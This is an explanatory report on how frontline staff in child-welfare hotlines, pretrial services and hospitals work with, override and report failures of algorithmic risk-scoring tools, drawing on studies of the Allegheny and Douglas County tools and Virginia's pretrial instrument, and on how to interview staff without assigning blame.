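# How frontline staff experience and report failures of algorithmic decision-support tools

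## Risk scores and the staff who work with them

A decision-support tool is software that gives a score, an alert or a recommendation to a person, who then makes the decision. Child-abuse hotlines use these tools to help decide which reports to investigate, courts use them to help judges decide whether to release defendants before trial, and hospitals use them to warn nurses and doctors about patients who may be getting worse. Many produce a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely a given outcome is for a person or case. Frontline staff are the people, such as call screeners, nurses and pretrial officers, who apply the output to individual cases. They see a tool's mistakes one case at a time, often before its designers do, so agencies and researchers who want to know how a tool fails ask them.

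A screener who disagrees with a score may have found a fault in the software, may have information that the software can't access, or may be wrong. Detailed public documentation of two child-welfare tools shows how each of these happens.

### From records to a number

When an American child-welfare agency receives a report of suspected abuse or neglect, called a referral, it first decides whether to send it for investigation (screen it in) or close it without one (screen it out). Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for this decision since August 2016. Douglas County, a fast-growing, fairly rich suburb of Denver, added the Douglas County Decision Aide in February 2019. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the research teams behind both tools.

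Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, set out how the second of these works. The team gathered old referrals from the Denver area and made one row of data for each child on each referral, 221,519 rows in all. A row holds the outcome, which is whether the child left home for an out-of-home placement within 24 months, and a long list of predictors: ages, earlier referrals and placements for everyone named, spells on public benefits, open court cases. After the team took out the predictors related to race, 460 remained. A statistical procedure then gave each predictor a weight, using this formula:

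p = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₆₀x₄₆₀

The x's are the predictors for one child, the b's are the weights, and p is the estimated probability of removal. The weights are chosen by lasso regression, which finds the best fit to the old cases while capping the sum of the weights' absolute values. The cap pushes many weights to exactly zero, so predictors that add little drop out. In the second version of the Allegheny tool, this method kept 126 of 451 variables, as Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

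Staff see a score from 1 to 20 instead of the probability p. The designers ranked the probabilities across greater Denver and divided them into twenty equal-sized bands, so the lowest 5 percent get a 1 and the highest 5 percent get a 20. If a referral names several children, it gets the highest score among them.

So the score is a rank, and people can easily read too much into it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Douglas County, during the period studied, a score below 9 meant a chance of under 5 percent that the child would leave home within 24 months. A score of 20, the highest possible, meant a 35 percent chance, so about two in three children with that score would stay at home. In the Allegheny test data, a score of 20 corresponded to a placement rate of around 55 percent, so a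 caseworker who moved from one county to the other would find that the same score meant a different level of risk.

### How the score reaches the person who decides

In Douglas County, most referrals go to a RED ("read, evaluate, direct") team of at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, which meets in the morning to review the previous day's reports. The team discusses the report and the family's history, reaches a decision, and only then opens the score. The county settled on this order after a four-week trial in which it tried opening the score both before and after the decision. One worry was that a team that saw a high score first would screen the case in without further thought, an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence speaks against it. The score is not binding. Urgent cases go ahead without it because the state's system matches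 people to their records overnight, which delays the score.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk-scoring tool sets a default decision for some child welfare referrals. State law requires an immediate investigation of some allegations, and the tool matters for the rest, where the county has discretion. The screener takes the call, enters the people involved, checks them against the county's data warehouse and runs the tool. For most referrals, the screener and the supervisor then see a score. For the others, they see the default decision instead. Under the current rules, which the county's Department of Human Services described in an April 2024 review of research, the default is to screen a referral in if the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16. The default is to screen it out if the score is 1 to 12 and every child is aged 7 or older. Supervisors can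 reverse either default and, according to the department, regularly do. Investigators never see the score.

Public summaries of such rules can mislead. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, states that referrals above the top threshold must go to investigation, which does not fit with what the department writes elsewhere about supervisors' discretion. Anyone preparing to interview staff should get the procedure staff work from.

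An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, whether or not anyone records it as an override. A formal override is one that staff enter through the official procedure. Under the second version of Allegheny's tool, for example, a supervisor who wanted to screen out a high-risk referral had to justify it in writing. A workaround is an informal way to get a different result, such as changing an input to change the score, or adding a narrative for the judge. These terms fit Allegheny better than Douglas County. A RED team that screens out a referral with a score of 19 has gone against the score in some sense, but the software made no recommendation and there was no default to reverse.

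### A correct score that misleads

In an invented referral in Douglas County, a school nurse phones about an eight-year-old boy with a finger-shaped bruise on his upper arm. He has told her that his mother's new boyfriend grabbed him and that he does not want to go home. Nobody has reported the family before, and it has never received public benefits. The next morning, the RED team reads the nurse's account and decides to investigate. It then opens the risk score, which is 2.

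The score of 2 is calculated correctly. Because there are no earlier referrals, placements or benefit spells, most of the variables in the formula are zero and the total is low. The model uses a few facts about the current referral, such as how many victims, other children and adults it names and in what roles, but not what the caller alleges. A bruise and a missed dental appointment would produce the same score if the form listed the same people with the same histories. Few children with records like this boy's left home within two years, and a 2 accurately summarises that. But the team has to decide about this boy and his bruise, and a screener would be mistaken to treat the 2 as a judgement on the nurse's report.

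The Douglas County designers knew this, and the staff training said so explicitly. Allegheny's first version left out the current allegation as well. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains that an algorithm is best at assessing longer-term risk, and that only the screener could weigh the current allegation alongside it. That division of labour is sensible if everybody remembers it when making a decision. Allegheny's screeners wanted the allegation included, and the county agreed in the second version because the change made staff more confident in the score. Even then, the model uses only yes-or-no categories, such as physical maltreatment, truancy and neglect, so a light slap and a finger-shaped bruise could be recorded the same way.

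### What may lie behind a disagreement

A tool fails when its output is wrong, misleading or unusable for the decision at hand. The boy's score of 2 is therefore a failure if it misleads the team, even though the software computed it correctly. A failure mode is a recurring way of failing with a common cause, such as low scores for all first-time families with a fresh injury, rather than a single low score for one bruised child. Designers can repair a failure mode, and trainers can warn staff about it.

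If someone on the team says the score is wrong, there are at least four possible explanations, and they call for different fixes.

The tool may have malfunctioned, meaning that it did not do what its designers specified. For example, the software may have failed to count five earlier reports on file for the mother. Allegheny had a similar fault. Its programmers had set some variables to read from the tables that store data once a case is final, but at the time of the call the data was still in temporary tables. A glitch in the tool's first year also gave screeners some incorrect scores.

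A tool can also work as designed but lack a fact, as in the case of the bruise. Sometimes the missing fact is in old records. When Douglas County launched its tool, the matching rule linked a person to past records only if first name, last name, Social Security number and date of birth all matched. If the caller did not know the mother's date of birth, her history could stay unlinked. The software had followed its rule, so this is not strictly a malfunction, but it looks like one to the screener because a mother with five reports gets the same score as a mother with none. The designers tested the rule against another matching method and found that it did well on the whole, but still recommended additions, which the county adopted. In Allegheny, if a person has two identity numbers in the system, the tool can miss any history recorded under the second.

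The tool may also predict something other than what the decision depends on. The records contain removals from home, which Vaithianathan and colleagues call a proxy for the wider set of harms that a county wants to prevent. Allegheny's first version predicted both removal and a new referral within two years of a screen-out. High scores on the referral model could come from custody disputes in which people repeatedly called the hotline about the same issue, and the second version dropped that model.

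Under the first version of the placement score, staff followed the high-risk default in only about 61 percent of cases. One reason, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, was that many of these children were older and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to the screeners. The children's long histories had raised their scores, and hospital data confirmed that they faced a higher risk of serious injury, including self-inflicted injury. Staff could therefore be right that an allegation did not amount to abuse or neglect, even when the score correctly indicated that the child was in danger. The department concluded that it should look for ways to steer such teenagers to other kinds of support, outside the child-welfare system.

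Finally, the staff may be mistaken about the family or the tool. In recorded Douglas County meetings, caseworkers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, though the model does not use them. Allegheny reports that before the tool, staff screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones. These figures need careful interpretation because the risk levels come from the model's own scores. But only 1 percent of the low-risk referrals that staff screened in led to a placement within two years, and it is hard to believe that all of those investigations were worthwhile.

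More than one explanation can apply to the same referral. Records of the mother's history might have been lost, and the boy's mother might also have a new boyfriend whom no record mentions.

### Why accuracy tests are not enough, and why testimony is not either

Designers usually report accuracy as the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the outcome happened has a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not. Random scores would give an AUC of 50 percent, and Allegheny's second version reached about 76 percent. AUC is a useful average over thousands of cases, but it doesn't show which cases the model ranks badly or why.

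The result of such a test also depends on the designers' choices. The test compares predictions with removals, so a model that predicts removal well will pass even where the decision depends on something else. The Allegheny team used only the referrals that staff had screened in, 45,801 of 82,211, so the test has no direct evidence of what investigating the others would have led to. The historical records were also complete, whereas a screener runs the tool halfway through data entry. The reported result can also be wrong. The first Allegheny report gave an AUC of between 76.9 and 78.3 percent. The researchers later found that siblings could be split between the training and test data, and the county now gives 70 percent for that version.

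The designers looked for harm outside their own outcome measure. In hospital data, the odds of a medical encounter for injury were 1.73 times as high after a high-risk referral as after others, according to Vaithianathan and colleagues. This is decent evidence that high scores track real danger across a population, but it doesn't help with an individual case in which the score leaves out a bruise.

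Monitoring after launch can also miss errors. Douglas County's system tracks the 100-day average of each predictor and raises an alert if it drifts. Its designers point out that if half the people in the data are men and half are women, accidentally swapping the two codes would greatly reduce accuracy without changing the average.

Staff can notice things that these checks miss because they have the caller's account in front of them, but they can't see the inputs or weights behind the score. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' summary of interviews by Kawakami and colleagues, screeners did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them; some reran it with slightly altered details to try to work it out. In an earlier county survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally met a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said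 they frequently did. The survey figures don't show how many of these scores came from a malfunction and how many from a missing fact or a misunderstanding. Finding out would require the inputs the tool used on the day, the referral as the screener read it, and some record of what happened to the child.

Staff testimony is even harder to use because the scores are probabilities. Of 100 Douglas County children with a score of 20, about 65 would not be removed from home within two years. A caseworker may accurately remember several of them as false alarms even if the tool works as its designers claimed. Automation bias creates the opposite problem, because a screener who goes along with a misleading score has no disagreement to report. If the team had accepted the boy's score of 2 and closed his referral, an interviewer who asked about wrong scores would probably never have heard of him.

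## How staff depart from a score, and what the records show of it

A tool's database usually holds the score, the recommendation and the final decision for each case. Anyone who plans to interview staff should go through it first, because it shows at which scores, and in which offices and months, staff depart from the tool. It doesn't capture a good deal of disagreement, though, because staff can disagree without entering a formal override, sometimes in ways that look like agreement in the records.

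### Calculating an override rate

The override rate is the number of decisions that went against the tool's recommendation, divided by the number of cases in which the tool made a recommendation and staff were free to reject it. In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) analysed decisions at Allegheny County's hotline after removing every referral that left staff no choice, such as the abuse allegations that Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate. Including those referrals would have made staff seem to agree with high scores when they were only obeying the law.

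Take an invented hotline with defaults like Allegheny's. In a year, its staff have a free choice on 1,000 referrals.

| Score band | Default | Referrals | Decisions against the default | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Screen in | 200 | 70 | 35% |
| Middle | None | 400 | n/a | n/a |
| Low | Screen out | 400 | 40 | 10% |

Staff override the tool in 110 of the 600 cases that have a default, or 18 percent. Dividing by all 1,000 cases would give 11 percent, which is too low because the middle band has no default to override. Staff reject the tool's advice to investigate in about one case in three and its advice to close a referral in one in ten, and this difference is the main pattern, which the overall rate hides.

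If staff often screen out calls with high scores, the model may be predicting something the decision doesn't depend on, as with the Allegheny teenagers whose long histories raised their scores. If staff screen in calls with low scores, callers may be describing things the model has no data on, like the bruise on the eight-year-old's arm. But a hotline might also screen out high-scoring calls only because it is short of investigators, and the rates would look the same.

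Allegheny's actual override rate for scores at the top of the scale was close to the invented one. Cheng and Chouldechova counted 1,494 discretionary referrals from December 2016 to July 2018 that triggered the screen-in default. Staff overrode the default in about 37 percent of these referrals, in line with the county's own figure.

Published figures for courts often give only the overall rate at which judges follow recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one treatment group followed the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, 70 percent of the time. The other 30 percent could be mostly releases or detentions, and could fall more heavily on some defendants. In Kentucky, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants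 than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. Analysts can find such a pattern only by splitting the overrides by direction and by group.

Differences in caseload can also distort comparisons between workers. Suppose two supervisors at the invented hotline each override 35 percent of high-band defaults and 10 percent of low-band ones. One reviews 80 high-band and 20 low-band referrals, and the other reviews 20 and 80. The first will have an overall override rate of 30 percent and the second a rate of 15 percent, purely because of the cases they were given. Comparing them within each band removes the difference, but it leaves fewer cases in each comparison. If a supervisor overrides 10 of 20 high-band defaults, her rate is 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 72 percent, so she may be no different from her colleagues.

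Changes in the rate at which staff depart from a score are often the most useful clue to a malfunction. If every worker's rate jumps in the same week, the cause is probably something they share, such as a software update or a new policy. A slow fall is harder to interpret, because staff may have come to trust a reliable tool or may have stopped checking its scores.

All of these calculations require the score that staff saw at the time. Until February 2019, a fault in Allegheny's system set some of the model's inputs to zero, so screeners often saw a score that was too low. Cheng and Chouldechova had both the score shown on the screen and a corrected one. Among similar referrals with the same score on the screen, staff were about 12 percentage points more likely to screen in those whose score was too low than those whose score was right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), an earlier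 study of the same fault, concluded that many of these departures were appropriate. An analyst with only the corrected scores would see staff agreeing with a high score and miss that they had departed from the lower one on the screen.

### Senior and junior screeners

Cheng and Chouldechova also examined whether experience changes how closely screeners follow the score. They divided Allegheny's 76 screeners into three groups. The 11 senior screeners had each handled at least 300 referrals before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. The 16 junior screeners had started after the launch and had each handled at least 300. The other 49 were temporary or occasional staff. The groups' referrals had almost the same average score, around 13, yet senior screeners sent more of them for investigation at every score.

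A worker who ignores the score can still screen in many referrals, so a high screen-in rate doesn't measure agreement with the tool. The researchers therefore estimated how much the chance of a screen-in rose with each extra point of score, after adjusting for the allegations, the people named, the month and the supervisor. It rose by about 0.8 percentage points for senior screeners and 1.1 for junior ones, or about 15 and 21 percentage points between a score of 1 and a score of 20. The estimates also imply that the gap between the two groups is widest at the lowest score, where seniors are about 10 percentage points more likely to screen in, and narrows to about 4 at the highest.

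The same calculation works for tools that make no recommendation, such as Douglas County's. If the screen-in rate were the same at every score, that would suggest that staff decide without the score.

The results are consistent with newcomers relying on the tool because they never learned to work without it, but differences in the cases could also explain the pattern. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes give the more complex cases to experienced screeners, and the data don't measure complexity or a caller's tone of voice. The results are also harder to interpret because the temporary staff followed the score about as loosely as the seniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova make no claim about which group decided better.

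### What pretrial officers do outside the log

Pretrial officers interview people who have been arrested, score their risk and report to the judge who decides whether to release them. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied this work. She first interviewed 26 pretrial supervisors and data analysts across 11 states, then concentrated on Virginia, where every agency uses the same tool and case-management system. She did 48 more interviews there, mostly with officers and their supervisors but also with 16 public defenders. She also visited eight jurisdictions, where she shadowed officers, sat in on bail hearings and went into two jails.

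Virginia's tool can be scored by hand. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), the officers' manual, assigns points to eight factors. For example, an officer adds 2 points each for a pending charge, a criminal history and a history of drug abuse, and 1 point for being unemployed. The total, which can reach 14, sets a risk level from 1 to 6. A grid called the Praxis then combines the risk level with the type of charge to produce a recommendation.

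A hypothetical defendant has a pending charge, a previous conviction and past drug use, and does odd jobs for about 25 hours a week. He scores 7 points (Level 4) if the officer treats him as unemployed, and 6 points (Level 3) if the officer counts the odd jobs as employment. If the officer also decides that his drug use was a brief experiment, he scores 4 points (Level 2). The manual sets the threshold for employment at 20 hours of regular, consistent work. But in one agency, an officer told Riley that any work for 20 hours counted, while a colleague said that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count.

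These two officers may both have believed they were following the rules. Another officer described a more deliberate practice. When a defendant was on the borderline between recommendations for and against release, this officer would return to the employment and drug-history answers and "play with it and change it to see where it falls." The change usually made no difference, but in a few cases it did, and the officer sometimes let the more favourable result stand if it seemed legitimate. A database that holds only the final answers would show that the officer had followed the tool.

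Officers can also argue against a recommendation without changing it. Virginia's system has a field for mitigating and aggravating considerations, which officers can fill in without entering an override. In a jurisdiction with no formal override procedure, the head of pretrial services built a good relationship with the judges, partly by bringing cake to their meetings, and got a narrative written by her supervisors added to the papers that judges read. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, which leaves local officers little room to alter them. But its Supreme Court tells officers to write reports on defendants' finances, conduct and history, which they can use to try to persuade the judge.

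Riley counts all of this as overriding and describes each practice by four attributes. Formality is how far rules, policies or conventions govern it. Traceability is whether a record of it exists and can be linked to a particular officer. Observability is who can see it happen, such as the judge or the public. Enforceability is whether it breaks an explicit rule. Applying these attributes to Virginia's published rules and Riley's interviews separates four practices that a single count of overrides would confuse or miss.

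| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a different staff recommendation | Set procedure | Recorded, with a written reason | Supervisor and court | Allowed, within a cap |
| Adding considerations for the judge | Official field, but no override | Text remains, outside the override count | Court | Breaks no explicit rule |
| Re-entering an answer to change the result | No procedure | Final answer remains | Normally the officer alone | Depends on whether the answer fits the manual's definition |
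| Supervising someone more or less closely without recording it | No procedure | None | Officer and defendant | Breaks the rule on recording changes |

In its *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services responded to a report that some staff overwrote a defendant's original supervision level, some described the change only in their notes, and some simply changed how they supervised the person. The department told staff to enter every change in the proper field, because otherwise nobody could evaluate the policy.

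The attributes don't include the officer's motive or the direction of the override. One officer recommended jail for a homeless daily heroin user because she feared he would die if released, although the tool predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not self-harm. Another officer with the same worry might recommend release with drug counselling. Riley also found that some officers added conditions because a first-time defendant had no history to judge by, and that some feared blame if a released defendant committed a serious crime. An analyst can find the overrides in the data but has to ask the officers why they made them.

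Some cases are never scored. In Virginia, the assessment requires an interview in jail, and officers suspected that jail staff who wanted to avoid arranging one sometimes reported that the defendant had declined. Override rates don't include these defendants. A count of unscored cases at each jail would show which jails to investigate.

Fields whose names suggest that they record departures from a tool can also be misleading. Virginia's system has a field for whether the court's decision was consistent with the staff recommendation. If an officer overrides the Praxis and the judge agrees with the officer, the field is marked yes, although both departed from the tool. The system also keeps only the last recommendation, so if an officer updates a report for a later bond hearing, the new recommendation replaces the original.

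### How a cap changes the record

Virginia limits how often staff may override the Praxis. Riley describes the limit as a guideline that officers should override no more than 15 percent of recommendations. The department's own wording applies the limit to agencies, each of which must follow the Praxis at least 85 percent of the time, and says a supervisor should approve each override. Officers in the same agency can therefore override at very different rates. If an agency's only two officers handle 100 cases each, and one overrides 30 recommendations while the other overrides none, the agency is exactly at its limit. Still, an officer may well treat 15 percent as a personal limit.

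Suppose a staff member disagrees with 25 of 100 recommendations. She records 15 formal overrides and deals with the other 10 informally, changing a borderline answer in 4 cases and writing a note for the judge in 6. Her recorded override rate is 15 percent, but she disagreed with 25 percent of the recommendations, so the log omits 40 percent of her disagreements.

The next year, a faulty link to the court database starts leaving out old convictions, and she disagrees with 35 recommendations but again records 15. The year after, programmers repair the link and improve the tool, and she disagrees with only 16 but still records 15. The log shows the same rate in all three years, so a manager who relied on it would notice neither the fault nor the repair.

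The 15 overrides she records are also unlikely to be a random sample of her disagreements with the tool. She might save formal overrides for serious charges, where she wants her dissent on file, and help minor defendants by changing an answer instead. All 15 recorded overrides could then favour detention and all 10 informal ones release. Anyone reading the log would conclude that she is consistently harsher than the tool, although she was more lenient in 10 of the 25 disagreements.

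Riley's interviews show that officers use these methods and that written explanations offer a way around the limit. They don't show how often officers do so. The figures in this example are invented. Some officers don't need a workaround. One told Riley that nobody should override the tool, because it gives the best results when officers apply it faithfully. Another, in a neighbouring jurisdiction, overrode scores so freely that the state questioned him. He was never punished, but he understood that the state occasionally reviewed his compliance rate.

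There is a reasonable case for capping overrides, because if officers can override freely, two similar defendants can get different recommendations depending on who interviewed them, which is one of the problems the tool is meant to solve. But an officer who has used up her overrides can no longer openly exercise the discretion that agencies and vendors cite when they defend these systems. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed ten documents about controversial American risk-assessment tools and found that all ten emphasised human discretion. Northpointe, the developer of the criminal-justice tool COMPAS, wrote that agencies should encourage staff to override the computed risk where appropriate.

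An analyst can look for signs that a cap on overrides is shaping the data. Many agencies or officers may have override rates just under 15 percent. Formal overrides may be common early in a reporting period and rare towards the end, while notes to the judge become longer. Total scores may cluster just below the boundary between two risk levels, or one officer may classify far more defendants as employed than colleagues who interview similar people. Each of these patterns can have an innocent cause, but each gives an interviewer specific cases to ask about.

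### Scores that staff open and ignore

When a tool gives only a score, with no default or recommendation, staff can disregard it without leaving a record in a database. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where this may have happened. The county's child-protection teams discuss up to four referrals in an hour. In December 2021 they began receiving a risk score from 1 to 20, from a model with the same number of predictors and amount of training data as Douglas County's. Because of a technical limitation, the software could display the score only in morning sessions, so the researchers could use the afternoon sessions as a comparison group.

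Researchers used 129,479 records, each for one child on one referral, from October 2020 to September 2023. Access to the score made teams somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk referrals. When teams did screen one in, they were somewhat more likely to send it to a less intrusive assessment instead of a formal investigation. The researchers found no such change for higher-risk referrals. The effects were modest and faded after the first months.

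Recorded use of the score rose over the same period, which the researchers had not expected from their conversations with screeners. So teams opened the score more often while it influenced them less. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that staff may have learned to disregard it, or may have absorbed its logic so well that they no longer needed to see it. They also suggest that the model may have become less accurate. These explanations call for very different responses. An interviewer could start to separate them by asking staff to guess the score before opening it, since people who have absorbed the model's logic should guess fairly well.

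The evidence for the effect is weaker than the number of records suggests. Morning teams screened in 48 percent of referrals and afternoon teams 37 percent, even though the average risk score was the same, so the sessions differed in ways unrelated to the tool. Comparing the gap between sessions before and after the tool's launch could account for those differences. The researchers describe their design as such a comparison, but they acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the two sessions apart before the launch. The fading of the effect could also be partly an artefact. Staff sign up for sessions as their schedules allow, so someone who learned from the score in the morning could apply the lesson in the afternoon, which would shrink the gap. The researchers think this unlikely because each person used the tool only occasionally.

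A usage rate can also overstate neglect if it includes cases in which staff could not have used the score. Teams acknowledged the score in 4,424 of 12,243 records from after the launch, or 36 percent. But only 5,864 of those records came from morning sessions, and the set-up implies that all the recorded use took place in those sessions. If so, teams acknowledged the score about three times in four when they could.

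The county deliberately did not tell staff what to do at any given score, but the display coloured each score, from green to red. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just below and just above each change of colour, whose predicted risks were nearly the same. They found no effect at most boundaries. But teams were more likely to screen in referrals and open formal investigations just above the change from orange to red, so some staff may have read the colour as a recommendation. An interviewer in such a county should ask staff what they think red means.

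### Choosing cases and people to ask about

At the invented hotline, an interviewer with time for 30 cases might take 10 of the 70 high-score screen-outs and 10 of the 40 low-score screen-ins. The other 10 should be cases in which the decision matched the score, because these include the workarounds and the silently ignored scores. Good candidates are referrals with reasons against the decision in their notes, cases in which someone ran the tool more than once, and cases with totals just below a boundary. The sample should also include a few ordinary agreements, since a misleading score that nobody questioned leaves no sign.

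Pairs of cases are especially useful in interviews. If two screeners reached opposite decisions on referrals with the same score and similar allegations, each can explain what mattered, and the interviewer can check whether the difference lay in the family, the caller's account or the screener's view of the tool. If the override rate jumped one week, the interviewer can also compare cases from just before and just after the jump.

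It is better to interview both temporary and full-time staff. In Allegheny, temporary staff made up 49 of the 76 screeners but handled only a quarter of the referrals. Choosing interviewees at random would mostly select people who seldom used the tool, while choosing in proportion to caseload would mostly select full-time staff. Senior screeners who often screen in low-scoring referrals can explain what they hear in calls that the model has no data on, and junior screeners can describe learning the job with a score on the screen.

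Officers who record no overrides are as important to examine as those with very high override rates. An officer with none may agree with the tool, never look at it, or settle every disagreement by changing an answer before saving the form.

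## Asking about disagreement without assigning blame

A pretrial officer who changes a defendant's employment answer to lower his risk score may have broken a rule, and normally nobody else knows. An interviewer who asks about it is asking her to give evidence against herself. The interviewer can make answering safer by getting the employer to agree beforehand what may be done with the answers, and easier by wording the questions so that they don't accuse her.

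### Why staff stay silent

Suppose a hotline supervisor receives a referral with a score of 19, and the default is to screen it in. If she follows the default and the family turns out to be fine, the result is an unnecessary investigation that nobody will hold against her. If she screens it out and the child is later hurt, the file contains her name, the score and her written reason for rejecting it. Some of the officers Riley interviewed feared this kind of blame. A supervisor who has overridden a score has little to gain from talking about it.

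Nurses can also lose their licences. Reporting on a think tank run by the American Nurses Association, the health-technology news site HIT Consultant called the division of liability between nurse, hospital and developer "dangerously ambiguous". Wells and Park (2026) write in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a study for the AI Now Institute, that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. A nurse who doesn't know whether her hospital would back her has a reason to keep quiet, even when she was right.

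Monitoring adds to the risk. A Virginia officer who knows the state checks how often her agency follows the Praxis has a reason to say she follows it. Hospital nurses may have similar worries, though the recent figures are weak. Black Book Research, a market-research firm, polled 202 nurses in August 2026. According to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*, 51 percent said performance reviews or coaching used data from AI systems, 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, and 33 percent were less willing to report a near miss.

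With a random sample of that size, the 38 percent would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way. But TechTarget doesn't explain how Black Book found its nurses, and those who feel watched by software have more reason to answer a survey about it. The other 62 percent don't necessarily all feel unsafe, since some may have been neutral or may never have had anything to override. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) covers the same poll for another trade publication and adds no new evidence. The survey is most useful as a source of questions for interviewers, who could ask nurses at a particular hospital whether a manager has ever brought up their overrides in a review.

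Staff may also worry about how they will look. A screener who admits that she can't see why a family scored 19 may seem not to have paid attention in training. If she says the score is wrong, colleagues may assume she just dislikes computers. A friendly office doesn't remove these fears. In *Baseline assessment of patient safety culture in public hospitals in Kuwait*, 89.7 percent of answers about teamwork within units were positive, but only 27.7 percent were positive about whether the hospital responded to errors without punishment.

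### Why better-led wards can report more errors

In a study published in 1996, Harvard researcher Amy Edmondson found more drug errors in hospital units with good leadership, the opposite of what she had expected. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the study, which covered eight randomly chosen units in two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, medical investigators working independently of her looked for drug errors by reviewing charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted errors that had harmed patients or could have, and found rates ranging from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days.

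Edmondson also surveyed 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 replied. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had more detected errors. The rank correlation was 0.74, on a scale where 1 means two rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated.

Edmondson's explanation is that a detected error rate reflects both the errors people make and their willingness to disclose them. Two further results support it. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, observed all eight units and ranked them by how openly staff discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. Edmondson also separated the errors by how they had been found. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79, while those also found in chart reviews correlated at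 only 0.31. If good managers had simply run more error-prone units, the correlation should also have been strong for errors found in the charts.

With eight units, the gap between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be due to chance, and Edmondson acknowledges that her data can't separate actual errors from detected ones. But the interviews support the same conclusion. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that her manager made her feel "on trial". Harvard Magazine reports that managers in the more open units often discussed their own mistakes with staff.

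The same thing could distort reports about software. Suppose an alert misfires 40 times a month on each of two wards, but nurses report 20 of the misfires on the first ward and only 2 on the second. A manager who goes by the number of complaints will wrongly conclude that the alert works better on the second ward, and will send the engineers to the first. An interviewer should therefore spend at least as much time with quiet teams as with those that report often, especially where the log contains many overrides but nobody has reported a problem.

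### Just culture and the test of a competent peer

A just culture is a policy that separates honest error and reasonable judgement from recklessness, so that people can report without fear. Psych Safety's *Just Culture* traces the idea to a 1997 book by James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. David Marx adapted it for hospitals, and Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, developed it further.

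Marx's 2001 primer for health-care executives distinguishes human error, negligence, reckless conduct and knowing violations, according to *Patient Safety And The "Just Culture"*, a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). Marx later used three classes: human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. A screener who mistypes a date of birth and gets a misleading score has made a human error. If she stops reading the notes on low-scoring referrals because the queue is long, she is taking a shortcut that increases the danger, which is at-risk behaviour. If she closes referrals unread although she knows that children could be hurt, she is being reckless and may deserve discipline.

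An override doesn't have to fall into any of these classes, because a supervisor who screens out a case scored 19 is using discretion that the agency gave her. Workarounds are harder to classify. Under a strict reading, an officer who counts odd jobs as employment, although she knows the manual doesn't, has committed a knowing violation, but her reason for doing so may be what the designers most need to hear. If an agency copies a hospital's policy without adding a line about workarounds, the policy won't protect her.

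To decide whether someone deserves blame, managers can first use Reason's foresight test to check whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as likely to increase the risk. They can then use the substitution test. In Vietnam Airlines' guidance, peers judge whether someone else, equally motivated, competent and qualified, could have made the same error in similar circumstances. If so, the person who made the error is probably blameless. If not, managers check whether poor training or another fault in the system explains it, and consider negligence only if no such fault does.

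Suppose the supervisor screened out the report that scored 19 because it looked like another round in a custody dispute, and the child was injured three months later. The agency could give five experienced supervisors from other offices the file as it stood on the day of her decision. If two of them would also have closed it, she passes, because the test is whether a competent peer could have made the same decision, not whether most would have.

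The agency should remove the injury from the file before reviewers judge the decision. The philosopher Kneer found that laypeople's judgements of whether someone acted reasonably shift with the outcome, even though the legal standard depends only on the situation at the time. Reviewers who know that a child was hurt will probably find the decision less reasonable. They can still guess the outcome if the agency sends them only cases that ended badly, so it should include similar cases that ended well.

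The main objection to just culture is that it can excuse bad decisions, including careless ones. Healthcare Risk Management's *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* warns that never punishing anyone can hamper efforts to reduce errors, but a just culture still allows discipline for recklessness.

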